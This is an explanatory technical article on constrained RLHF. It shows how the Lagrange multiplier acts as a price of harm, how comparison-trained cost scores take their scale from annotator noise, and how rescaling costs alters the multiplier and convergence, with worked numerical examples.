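# Arbitrary cost scales and exploited cost models: what distorts the price of harm in constrained RLHF

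## How constrained training puts a price on harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against scores learned from people's judgments. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A separate network learns to predict which response they will choose, and training shifts the language model towards responses that this network scores highly. Constrained RLHF uses two such networks, one for helpfulness and one for harm. It maximizes the average helpfulness score while holding the average harm score under a limit. The weight that enforces the limit is known as a Lagrange multiplier. Under certain conditions, it is the price of harm, meaning the amount of helpfulness that training gives up to avoid one more unit of harm.

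### The constrained problem

The policy, π, is the language model being trained. For each prompt x, it gives a probability distribution over possible responses y. The reward model, R, scores each response for helpfulness, and the cost model, C, scores it for harm. A higher cost means a more harmful response.

Training also penalizes the policy, π, for moving away from its starting model, π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the starting model would seldom give. This KL penalty preserves language quality and limits how far training can exploit errors in the learned scores. A smaller β allows stronger optimization.

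With a cost threshold t, the problem is:

maximize E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[C] ≤ t

Both averages are taken over prompts and the policy's responses to them. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still give some harmful responses if enough of its other responses score low.

### Deriving the price

The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the limit into the objective, with a multiplier λ that cannot be negative. The result is the Lagrangian:

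L(π, λ) = E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ·(E[C] − t)

The solution maximizes L over policies and minimizes it over λ. When the average cost is above t, a larger λ lowers L, so λ rises and the penalty on cost grows. When the average cost is below t, λ falls.

Suppose first that λ is fixed. The term λt is then a constant, and what remains is ordinary RLHF with the single score R − λC. Its best policy, here called q, has an explicit formula:

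q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp((R − λC)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The proof starts by rearranging the formula to get R − λC = β·ln(q/π₀) + β·ln Z(x). Substituting this into the objective for one prompt cancels the π₀ terms and leaves β·ln Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ q). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes at π = q. The optimal policy is therefore the starting model with each response made more or less likely according to its reward minus λ times its cost.

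Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this formula to remove the policy from the problem. With q in place of π, the Lagrangian becomes a function of λ alone:

g(λ) = β·E[ln Z(x)] + λt

The slope of g is t minus the average cost under q. Its curvature is the average variance of the cost under q, divided by β. This is never negative, so g is convex and the average cost never increases as λ rises. Finding the best multiplier is therefore a one-dimensional search for the λ at which the average cost equals t.

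The price follows from asking what a slightly looser threshold is worth. Let V(t) be the highest value of E[R] − β·KL that any policy can reach under threshold t. If some policy has an average cost strictly below t (Slater's condition), V(t) equals the minimum of g. A change in t affects that minimum directly, through the term λt, and indirectly, by shifting the best λ. But g is flat at its minimum, so a small shift in λ has no first-order effect on its value. This is the envelope theorem at work, and only the direct effect survives:

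dV/dt = λ, at the optimal λ

Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price. The Queen Mary University of London lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain the idea with a firm that has a limited stock of raw materials. The shadow price of a material is the extra profit one more unit would bring, and so what the firm would pay for that unit. In constrained RLHF, permitted harm corresponds to the raw material, and reward minus the KL penalty corresponds to the profit.

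Chittepu and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction of the optimal λ. They sampled several responses per prompt from a fixed model, kept the one with the highest R − λC, and varied λ. For Llama-3.2-3B, their method had computed an optimal λ of 0.6. With smaller values, the responses exceeded the cost limit. With larger values, they met it but lost more helpfulness than necessary. Qwen-2.5-3B showed the same pattern around its own optimal value.

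### When the multiplier is a price

Constrained training puts a price on harm only if the limit binds. If the policy would stay under the limit without any penalty, the optimal multiplier is zero, and loosening the limit gains nothing. A multiplier of zero therefore doesn't show how bad the remaining harm is.

The derivation also assumes an exact optimum. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) concludes that the optimal policy is unique, because the KL term makes the objective strictly concave. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the multiplier is also unique as long as the cost score varies between responses to the same prompt.

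Even at the exact optimum, λ is a marginal rate. Cheng's *CSE203B Convex Optimization* derives a sensitivity bound for minimization problems, which for this maximization problem becomes V(t + Δ) ≤ V(t) + λΔ. For large changes in the threshold, multiplying λ by the change will therefore generally overstate the gain from loosening and understate the loss from tightening.

Actual training runs have weaker guarantees. They usually alternate small updates to the policy and to λ, and the policy is a neural network, so the problem is no longer concave in the quantities that training adjusts. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that such updates can circle the solution without converging to it. In their simple bilinear example, each step moves the pair of variables slightly further from the solution,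 and only the average over all steps converges. But developers deploy the last version of the model, and the last λ in the training log may not be optimal.

A multiplier can also grow without affecting the policy, in which case its value is not a price of harm. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) trained a vision-language model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and commonly divides their scores by the spread within the group. The penalized score on a harmful prompt was 1 − (1 + λ)p, where λ is the multiplier and p is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help. Dividing by the spread cancels the factor 1 + λ. The multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet harm on held-out prompts was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% after training with no limit on harm.

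### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the constrained formulation to RLHF, with separate models for reward and cost. It also collected separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. When someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so a single overall preference forces annotators to settle the conflict themselves. Crowdworkers instead labeled each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

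Dai and colleagues trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. They first wrote the constraint to cover every response, but judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. They then alternated between updating the policy and updating λ, using a moving average of the cost scores to tell whether the policy was over the limit.

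The researchers ran the whole pipeline three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. In each round they collected new responses and judgments, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. By the crowdworkers' labels, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. Human raters also found Beaver-v3 more helpful. These results reflect the combined effect of the multiplier and the new prompts, data and scoring models, so they don't show how much each contributed.

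In a narrower experiment on the multiplier, Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with training on R − νC, where the weight ν stayed fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model against Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

At the optimal λ, the constrained problem has the same solution as ordinary RLHF on the fixed score R − λC, so some fixed weight must match the constrained optimum exactly. Huang and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they compute λ in advance from stored scores and then train the model once with λ held constant. Safe RLHF's advantage over seven fixed weights therefore cannot come from the constrained objective itself. It may come from gaps between the weights or from how λ changes during training.

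The implementation may also distort the price of harm, because it departs from the textbook problem. The code subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost, then divides the combined loss by 1 + λ. For a given λ, this amounts to maximizing R − λC with a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ)/2, which equals β only when λ is 1. The formulas above fit the problem as stated, but they fit Safe RLHF's logged multipliers only approximately.

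Later constrained methods still build on this formulation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard constrained objective and tests a new algorithm on it with the Beaver reward and cost models. Han sets two limits, one on harmful assistance and one on needless refusals, each with its own multiplier. Others tighten the constraint. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with one on the whole distribution of costs. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy produced during training to stay within the limit, because methods that adapt λ can exceed it before they converge. In its experiments, the standard alternating method exceeded the limit repeatedly.

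### A worked example

We can calculate the price of harm for one prompt with two possible responses. Response A is helpful but harmful, with R = 2 and C = +2. Response B is a refusal, with R = 0 and C = −2. The starting model picks each half the time, β is 1, and the threshold t is −1.

Let p be the probability of A. The average cost is 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. To keep it at or below −1, the policy can choose A at most 25% of the time. Without the limit, the optimal policy would choose A about 88% of the time, at an average cost of 1.52, so the limit binds.

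The optimal-policy formula gives the multiplier. A scores 2 − 2λ and B scores 2λ. The starting probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2 − 4λ

At p = 0.25 the left side is ln(1/3), or −1.099. Solving for λ gives 3.099/4, which is 0.775.

The derivative gives the same number. For this policy the KL divergence is p·ln(2p) + (1 − p)·ln(2(1 − p)), and the value to maximize is 2p minus that divergence. Its slope in p is 2 − ln(p/(1 − p)), or 3.099 at p = 0.25. Loosening the threshold t by one unit raises the permitted p by 0.25, so the slope in t is 3.099/4 = 0.775. As a direct check, moving t from −1 to −0.99 raises the best value from 0.3692 to 0.3769, a gain of about 0.77 per unit of t.

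Only 0.5 of this price is helpfulness in the everyday sense, which is the rise in average reward per unit of loosening. The other 0.275 comes from a smaller KL penalty, because a policy that gives A more often is closer to the even split it started from. "Reward gained" in the definition of the price always means reward minus that penalty.

The price also depends on where the threshold stands:

| Threshold t | Share of A at the optimum | Optimal λ | Best value V(t) |
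|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 12.5% | 0.986 | −0.066 |
| −1 | 25% | 0.775 | 0.369 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.225 | 1.369 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0 | 1.434 |

The price of harm rises as the limit tightens. At t = 2 the limit no longer binds and the price is zero, even though the policy gives the harmful response most of the time. The table also shows how quickly the marginal rate becomes inaccurate as the limit changes. Loosening the limit from t = −1 to t = 0 gains 0.631, less than a constant price of 0.775 would predict.

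Training on R − 0.775C with no limit would produce the same 25% policy, but a coarse search could easily miss that weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven values, with none between 0.5, which would give A half the time, and 1, which would give it 12% of the time. Their way of splitting the KL penalty would slightly lower the multiplier for the same policy, to 0.739.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the scores stand for, but reading 0.775 as a price of harm requires two further assumptions. One is that the cost score has a meaningful unit, since an operator learns little from a price per unit if nobody can say how much harm one unit is. In the example, the two responses are four units apart only because +2 and −2 were convenient numbers.

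The cost score must also track true harm, meaning harm judged by a standard independent of the cost model, such as fresh human labels. In Han's experiments, the limit on refusals was 10%, but an off-the-shelf scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. The refusal multiplier therefore rose to 2.8, even though an independent judge found needless refusals in only 2% of responses. Chittepu and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Raising λ from zero made the selected responses much less harmful according to the Beaver cost model, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. They blame GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. They may well be right, but comparing two automated scorers cannot establish which is closer to true harm.

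## What a comparison-trained cost score measures

Unlike the invented scores in the worked example, a real cost model's scores come from annotators' comparisons. Those comparisons contain no numbers, so turning them into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. According to Rizvi and Singh (2026), in *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities*, Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry proposed it independently in 1952. Applied to harm, it makes the probability of a judgment depend on the difference between two cost scores:

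P(y₁ judged more harmful than y₂) = σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂))

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The inverse function, the log odds ln(p/(1 − p)), gives the difference that matches an observed share p of judgments. Training adjusts the cost model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded judgments as closely as possible.

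### The free offset

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes no prediction. Rizvi and Singh describe the common remedy of requiring all the scores to sum to zero. This determines the constant but adds no information about harm.

Cost models have even more freedom, because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, which allows a different constant to be added to each prompt's scores. Suppose a cost model scores two answers about picking a lock at −1 and +1, and two answers about making a nerve agent the same way. Subtracting 10 from both nerve-agent scores would make the worse of those answers look milder than either lock-picking answer, but would not change any predicted judgment between answers to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*,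 find no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. Enough comparisons across prompts would link the prompts' scales and leave one free constant for the whole data set.

A trained network still gives every response a definite score. Where the comparisons don't determine the offset, it depends on the network's design, its starting weights and any penalty on large scores.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies reward functions that cannot be told apart even with unlimited data. It treats this ambiguity as harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the application. A free offset for each prompt meets this criterion when the weight on cost is fixed, because the offset multiplies the probability of every response to that prompt by the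 same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor. The offset does matter under a limit on average cost, since adding 10 to the scores for half of the prompts raises the average by 5 without any change in behavior. Safe RLHF's safety labels can supply a zero point that comparisons lack.

### Annotator noise as the unit

Multiplying the cost scores by a constant changes the predictions. If 75% of annotators judge y₁ more harmful than y₂, the score difference that predicts this is 1.10. Doubling it to 2.20 would predict 90%, and enough judgments would reveal the error. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, unlimited comparisons therefore determine the score differences between responses to the same prompt. In this sense the cost score has a unit, but the unit is a property of the annotators.

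The reason lies in where the formula comes from. In economics, a random utility model assumes that people pick the option with the highest utility, part of which the researcher cannot observe and treats as random. Sun and colleagues apply the idea to annotators: each response has a fixed underlying value, and each annotator perceives it with some bias. For harm, let h(y) be the underlying harm of a response. An annotator perceives

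h(y) + s·ε(y)

where ε is a random error and s sets the size of the errors. The annotator picks y₁ as more harmful when its perceived harm is higher, which happens when

ε(y₂) − ε(y₁) < (h(y₁) − h(y₂))/s

Suppose the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, and the probability that it falls below any value z is σ(z). The probability of picking y₁ is therefore σ((h(y₁) − h(y₂))/s). Comparing this with the Bradley-Terry formula gives

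C(y₁) − C(y₂) = (h(y₁) − h(y₂))/s

Choices depend only on the ratio of harm, h, to noise, s. If every h and s were ten times as large, annotators would make the same judgments with the same probabilities. Modelers therefore set s to one by convention, as Croissant (2020) does in *mlogit*, a guide to software for random utility models. Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that a scale can exist even though the data do not identify it. If the harms stay fixed, choices approach an even split and the scores bunch together as s grows, while choices become certain and score differences grow without limit as s shrinks towards zero.

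One unit of cost is the difference in harm at which 73% of judgments agree on which response is more harmful. How much harm that is depends on who is judging and how carefully.

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, complained that marketing researchers generally overlooked the fact that two data sets with different error variances yield coefficients of different sizes even when the true parameters are identical. The same applies to cost models. Suppose the underlying harm of two responses differs by 3, and two groups of annotators hold the same view of that harm but differ in how consistently they apply it. The more consistent group, with s = 1, agrees 95% of the time, and the cost model learns a difference of 3. The less consistent group, with s = 2, agrees 82% of the time, and the cost model learns a difference of 1.5.

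Quality control can therefore affect the unit of the cost score. Dai and colleagues began with about 200 candidate annotators and kept the 70 who scored at least 90% on a test graded against the researchers' answer keys. They also checked at least a tenth of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90%. These steps probably made the judgments more consistent and, if so, also spread the cost scores further apart.

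Annotators also differ from one another. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside a model get smaller coefficients for everything inside it. They also show that choice data cannot separate this kind of variation from other reasons people's coefficients rise and fall together. Annotators who see a large difference in harm but judge erratically can produce the same data as annotators who see a small difference and judge consistently.

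### When one response always loses

The size of a score difference comes entirely from disagreement among the judgments. Skalse and colleagues represent noise-free comparisons as a simple ordering. For single responses, any scores in the right order fit such data equally well, whether they are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300. Bradley-Terry training on unanimous judgments pushes the scores apart without limit.

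When every judgment of a pair goes the same way, the training loss is −ln σ(Δ), where Δ is the score difference in the direction the annotators chose. The loss is 0.049 at a difference of 3 and 0.0025 at 6, and it keeps falling as Δ grows, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (Fujii, 2023) restates a condition that Ford published in 1957. For the fit to be finite, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other, however the items are divided into two groups.

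Data for training language models rarely meet this condition. Sun and colleagues point out that each response usually appears in only one comparison, so it has either always won or always lost. If each response's score were fitted separately, every difference would grow without limit. A neural network instead computes scores from the text, so similar responses get similar scores, and conflicting judgments about them limit the differences. But a large network may learn to order every training pair correctly. After that, multiplying all its scores by a number above one always lowers the loss, and the scale depends on how long training lasts and how strongly it penalizes large scores.

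A single unanimous pair shows the effect of training time. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on the difference Δ in very small steps, starting from zero. If training time T is the learning rate times the number of steps, then Δ satisfies Δ + e^Δ = 1 + T. The difference is 2.18 at T = 10, 4.57 at T = 100 and 6.90 at T = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3, even though the annotators provide no new information.

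Regularization stops this growth, but at a point that the developer chooses. Suppose training runs to completion with an added penalty of μ times the average squared score. For the same pair, the best difference is where σ(−Δ) = μΔ/2:

| Penalty weight μ | Best score difference | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 89.4% |
| 0.01 | 3.91 | 98.0% |
| 0.001 | 5.83 | 99.7% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

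Dai and colleagues added a squared-score penalty of this kind to both of their scoring models to help them generalize and to stabilize training. The penalty's weight was 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the second and third. Every round also had other restraints, a limit of two epochs (passes through the data) and weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. Even so, cost scores from the first round may be on a different scale from later ones, especially since the data also changed.

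The cost threshold moved from 0 in the first round to −3 in the later ones, and how strict −3 is depends on the scale of the scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that the scores of Bradley-Terry reward models in general are relative and unbounded, which makes it hard to set a trustworthy cutoff between good and bad responses. Dai and colleagues compared their finished models by scoring all of them with one unified reward model and one unified cost model, so differences in scale between rounds could not affect that comparison.

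### Agreement and severity

If 95% of annotators judge one mildly rude reply to be slightly worse than another, the matching cost difference is 2.94. Now suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a question about a dangerous pathogen, one bad and the other catastrophic because it includes a correct technical detail that few annotators recognize. If 70% judge the catastrophic answer to be worse, the cost difference is 0.85. On the cost scale, the two rude replies are about three and a half times as far apart as the two pathogen answers.

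This could not happen if the noise were the same for every pair, because a larger difference in harm would then always produce more agreement. If the underlying difference is 1 for the rude replies and 10 for the pathogen answers, the scores above follow when s is 0.34 for the rude replies and 11.8 for the pathogen answers. Bradley-Terry training assumes a single s, so when annotators disagree about the pathogen answers because they are hard to judge, it scores those answers as similar in harm. The annotators report only which response is worse, and their labels can't correct this error unless they also report how much worse it is.

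Cost scores can still track severity where large differences in harm are easy to see. That is plausible for open threats or insults, but much less so for harms that take expertise to recognize.

An experiment by Fujii shows that scores learned from comparisons can have the right order but the wrong spacing. A network was given pairs of handwritten digits and trained only on which image showed the higher number, with ties broken at random. Its average scores were in the right order, from 0.06 for zeros to 21.85 for nines. But the steps between neighboring scores ranged from 1.33 (between 5 and 6) to 4.14 (between 8 and 9), even though the digits are evenly spaced. The step from 1 to 2 was 3.58, which implies that a 2 beats a 1 about 97% of the time. Under the experiment's rule a 2 always beat a 1, so if the digits had been perfectly legible, the best-fitting difference would have been infinite.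 Fujii attributes the finite difference to ambiguous handwriting, although the short training run of five epochs may also have contributed.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In Xing's model, the log odds of a judgment equal a default tendency plus the true difference in value times the attention the pair receives. If attention is equal everywhere and there are no default tendencies, the scores differ from the true values only in scale, but unequal attention can reverse a ranking.

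In Xing's example, adapted here to responses, A, B and C have true harms of 2, 1 and 0. The log odds of annotators judging one response more harmful than another are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, for a small ε. Most annotators are therefore right on each pair. But with C set at zero, the best-fitting scores are about 2.67ε for A and 3.33ε for B, because B's large margin over C raises its score. The cost model would rank B as the most harmful response. Collecting more judgments of the same kind would not help, since choices alone cannot separate true differences from the effects of attention and default tendencies.

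Real votes show some evidence of such inconsistencies. If Bradley-Terry scores fit perfectly, the log odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. No set of scores could account for 4.2% of the sum of squares of the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce it. The votes also concern overall preference, and judgments of harm may behave differently.

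The score differences also depend on the assumed distribution of the noise. Sun and colleagues describe a version with normally distributed errors, known as the Thurstonian model. In that model, 95% and 70% agreement correspond to differences of 1.64 and 0.52, a ratio of 3.1 rather than the 3.5 given by logistic errors. For 99% and 70% agreement, the ratio is 4.4 with normal errors and 5.4 with logistic ones. The choice of noise model therefore matters most for pairs on which annotators are nearly unanimous.

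Sun and colleagues argue that none of this need matter for a reward model, which only has to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward ranks the same response highest. This is a good argument when a system generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Constrained training, however, averages the cost over many responses and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. Both steps depend on the spacing between scores as well as their order.

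### Why economists can read prices from choices

Economists who study choices face the same arbitrary unit but still derive prices from it. In Croissant's example, a traveler's utility depends on travel time and fare, with coefficients of 1.5 per hour and 0.05 per dollar. Neither coefficient means anything alone, but their ratio of 30 means that the traveler would pay up to $30 to save an hour. Croissant also fits a model to real trips between Ontario and Quebec. The coefficients for car travel are −0.0140 per minute and −0.0285 per dollar, which makes an hour worth $29.53.

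The method works because both coefficients come from one model of the same choices. If the underlying coefficients are a for time and b for money, the model estimates a/s and b/s, where s reflects how erratically travelers choose. Dividing one estimate by the other cancels s and leaves a/b. If travelers chose twice as erratically, both estimated coefficients would halve, but the value of their time would stay the same. The ratio can still be hard to estimate precisely. Carson (2019) shows that its standard error is undefined, because the true money coefficient might be arbitrarily close to zero.

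The multiplier λ is also a ratio, an amount of reward per unit of cost, but in Safe RLHF the two scores come from separate judgments with separate errors. Let s₁ be the noise in the helpfulness judgments and s₂ the noise in the harm judgments. The reward model measures helpfulness in units of s₁, and the cost model measures harm in units of s₂. To express a given exchange rate between underlying helpfulness and underlying harm, λ must therefore equal that rate multiplied by s₂/s₁. If the harm judgments became twice as noisy and nothing else changed, the same trade-off would require a λ twice as large.

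Swait and Louviere's test for the relative scale of two data sets cannot supply the missing factor here, because it compares parameters that might be the same in both sets. Judgments of helpfulness and harm are responses to different questions, so they have no common parameter to compare.

Training a single network on both kinds of judgment would not solve the problem either, because Safe RLHF's annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness independently. Their labels therefore don't show how much of one people would give up for the other. By contrast, a traveler who takes a slower, cheaper train gives up time for money, and many such choices show the rate at which people make that trade. The traveler's price is also in dollars, a unit that exists outside the model, whereas the units of reward and cost come from the noise in people's judgments and the way developers train on them.

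## What rescaling the cost does to the multiplier and the policy

Changing the unit of the cost score changes the multiplier even if the trained model stays the same. If the threshold isn't rescaled along with the scores, the model changes too.

### The transformation rules

Suppose a developer replaces every cost C with aC + b, where a is positive, and replaces the threshold t with at + b. The limit becomes E[aC + b] ≤ at + b. Subtracting b and dividing by a gives E[C] ≤ t, so the same policies meet the limit. The objective, E[R] − β·KL, doesn't contain the cost, so the best policy is also unchanged.

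The multiplier does change. Call the new one λ′. The penalty in the Lagrangian is λ′·(E[aC + b] − at − b), which simplifies to aλ′·(E[C] − t). This equals the old penalty when

λ′ = λ/a

The offset b cancels, so it doesn't affect the multiplier. Interpreting the multiplier as a price gives the same rule. If a is 2, one unit on the new scale represents half as much harm as one unit on the old scale, so loosening the threshold by one unit gains half as much reward.

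Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) set the threshold to zero for simplicity when they state the constrained problem in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*. The rule shows that this loses no generality, because subtracting a threshold t from every cost makes the threshold zero without changing the policy or λ.

A similar rule holds for the reward. If R and β are both multiplied by s, the whole objective is multiplied by s. The best policy stays the same and λ becomes sλ, because each extra unit of permitted harm now adds s times as many reward points. If only R is multiplied by s, the objective becomes s(E[R] − (β/s)·KL). The best policy can then change, because the KL penalty is weaker relative to the reward when s > 1.

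Now suppose the costs change but the developer keeps the old threshold. On the original scale, the limit becomes

E[C] ≤ (t − b)/a

With no offset, stretching the costs moves the effective threshold towards zero. That loosens a negative threshold, tightens a positive one and leaves a threshold of zero unchanged. If a new cost model spread the same responses 20% further apart, Dai and colleagues' later threshold of −3 would permit what a threshold of −2.5 permitted before, while their first-round threshold of 0 would permit the same responses as before. An offset shifts the limit whatever the threshold is.

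Huang and colleagues avoid the offset problem by requiring the trained model to be safer on average than the starting model by a fixed margin. An offset adds the same amount to both models' average costs, so it cancels, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. The margin is still in cost units, though, so if the costs are multiplied by *a*, the margin must be too.

One version of their method makes it easy to get the unit wrong. It replaces the cost model with a separate language model trained for safety alone, and infers each response's safety score from how much that training changed the response's probability. The score is the log of the probability ratio, multiplied by the KL coefficient used in the safety training. Huang and colleagues note that developers can reuse an existing safety-trained model if they know its coefficient. Assuming twice the true coefficient would double every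 score. If the margin stayed the same, the trained model would then make only half the intended improvement.

### Rescaling the worked example

In the earlier example, response A is helpful but harmful (R = 2, C = +2) and response B is a refusal (R = 0, C = −2). The starting model gives each half the time, and β is 1. A threshold of −1 permits A 25% of the time, and the multiplier is 0.775. If p is the share of A, the optimal policy satisfies

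ln(p/(1 − p)) = (reward gap − λ × cost gap)/β

The threshold determines p, and the formula then gives λ. The last column of the table is λ times the difference in cost between A and B.

| Change | Threshold | Share of A | λ | λ × cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 25% | 0.775 | 3.10 |
| Cost doubled | −2 | 25% | 0.387 | 3.10 |
| Cost doubled | −1 | 37.5% | 0.314 | 2.51 |
| Cost raised by 0.5 | −0.5 | 25% | 0.775 | 3.10 |
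| Cost raised by 0.5 | −1 | 12.5% | 0.986 | 3.95 |
| Cost halved | −0.5 | 25% | 1.549 | 3.10 |
| Cost halved | −1 | 0% | no finite value | – |
| Reward and β doubled | −1 | 25% | 1.549 | 6.20 |
| Reward doubled, β still 1 | −1 | 25% | 1.275 | 5.10 |

When the cost doubles and the threshold stays at −1, the multiplier λ drops from 0.775 to 0.314. Most of the drop comes from the change of unit, which alone would lower λ to 0.387. The rest is a real reduction in the penalty on harm, because the limit is now looser and the model gives the harmful answer about 50% more often. In both cases, the training log would show an average cost of −1, exactly on target.

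Halving the cost has a more drastic effect. Even a model that always refuses now has an average cost of −1, so a threshold of −1 permits only refusals. As the policy approaches always refusing, the multiplier grows without limit. If the costs shrank further, no policy could meet the threshold.

Doubling the reward alone leaves the share of A at 25%, but only because the example has two responses, so the threshold determines the whole policy. With three or more responses, many policies have the same average cost, and doubling the reward would generally select a different one because it makes the KL penalty relatively weaker.

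The multiplier λ depends on the KL coefficient β even when neither score changes. With the original scores and a threshold of −1, λ is 1.049 when β is 2 and 0.527 when β is 0.1, but the policy is the same in both cases. As β approaches zero, λ approaches 0.5, the reward gap divided by the cost gap.

### A price for a named pair

The product in the last column is 3.10 in every row where cost and threshold change together. Doubling the costs halves λ and doubles the gap between A and B, while adding the same constant to both costs leaves the gap unchanged. For any two given responses, λ times the difference in their costs therefore doesn't depend on the cost score's unit or zero point.

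This number is also easier to interpret than λ. Since the starting model gives A and B equally often, A would need a reward 3.10 points higher than B's for the trained model to give them equally often too. Its reward is only 2 points higher. The shortfall of 1.10, divided by β, gives log odds of −1.10 for A against B, so the trained model gives one A for every three Bs.

The result is still in reward points, whose unit is as arbitrary as the cost unit. Doubling R and β turns 3.10 into 6.20. Dividing by β removes this dependence as well and gives a change in log odds, which is 3.10 in both cases. Without the penalty, the model would give A about 7.4 times as often as B. With it, the model would give A a third as often as B, a 22-fold reduction in the odds.

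This invariance holds only when the cost score is shifted or uniformly stretched. A newly trained cost model may widen the gap between one pair of responses and narrow it for another, in which case no single factor converts the old multiplier into the new one. The product for a named pair is still meaningful, but only for that pair.

### How the unit affects the search for λ

The rules so far describe the optimum. The unit also affects how training gets there, because the size of each change in λ usually depends on the size of the cost scores. The simplest method adds a multiple of the violation:

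λ ← λ + η·(E[C] − t)

Here η is a learning rate, and any negative result becomes zero. Huang and colleagues point out that an earlier update of this type left out the last step, so λ could become negative.

Multiplying both the cost and the threshold by a makes every violation, and therefore every change in λ, a times as large. But the target value of λ is divided by a, so λ moves a² times as fast relative to its target. Doubling the cost and threshold is therefore equivalent to keeping the original scale and using four times the learning rate for λ.

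Rescaling the costs can determine whether training converges. In the worked example, suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.2 and the policy is fully re-optimized after every change. With the original costs, λ goes through 0.505, 0.701, 0.748 and 0.765 on its way to 0.775. With doubled costs and a threshold of −2, λ jumps to 1.009, far above the correct value of 0.387, and ends up alternating between 0.285 and 0.573. The policy then alternates between giving A 43% and 7% of the time. These average 25%, so a moving average of the cost would show the limit being met.

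Real training changes the policy gradually, so it would not follow these exact numbers. The factor of a² still applies, because the policy's updates depend on the product of λ and cost, which rescaling doesn't affect. Huang and colleagues searched for λ with a constant step size of one, starting from λ = 1. To repeat the search on costs twice as large, they would need a step size of one quarter and a starting λ of one half.

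Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier instead:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(E[C] − t)

This formula multiplies the violation by λ. Rescaling multiplies the violation by a and divides λ by a, so their product stays the same. If the starting value of λ is also divided by a, every later value is exactly 1/a of the original, and the learning rate α needs no adjustment.

But the multiplier's starting value does need adjusting, because starting at 1 with doubled costs is equivalent to starting at 2 with the original costs. Dai and colleagues set the starting value to 1, 0.5 and 1 in their three rounds, each of which had a new cost model.

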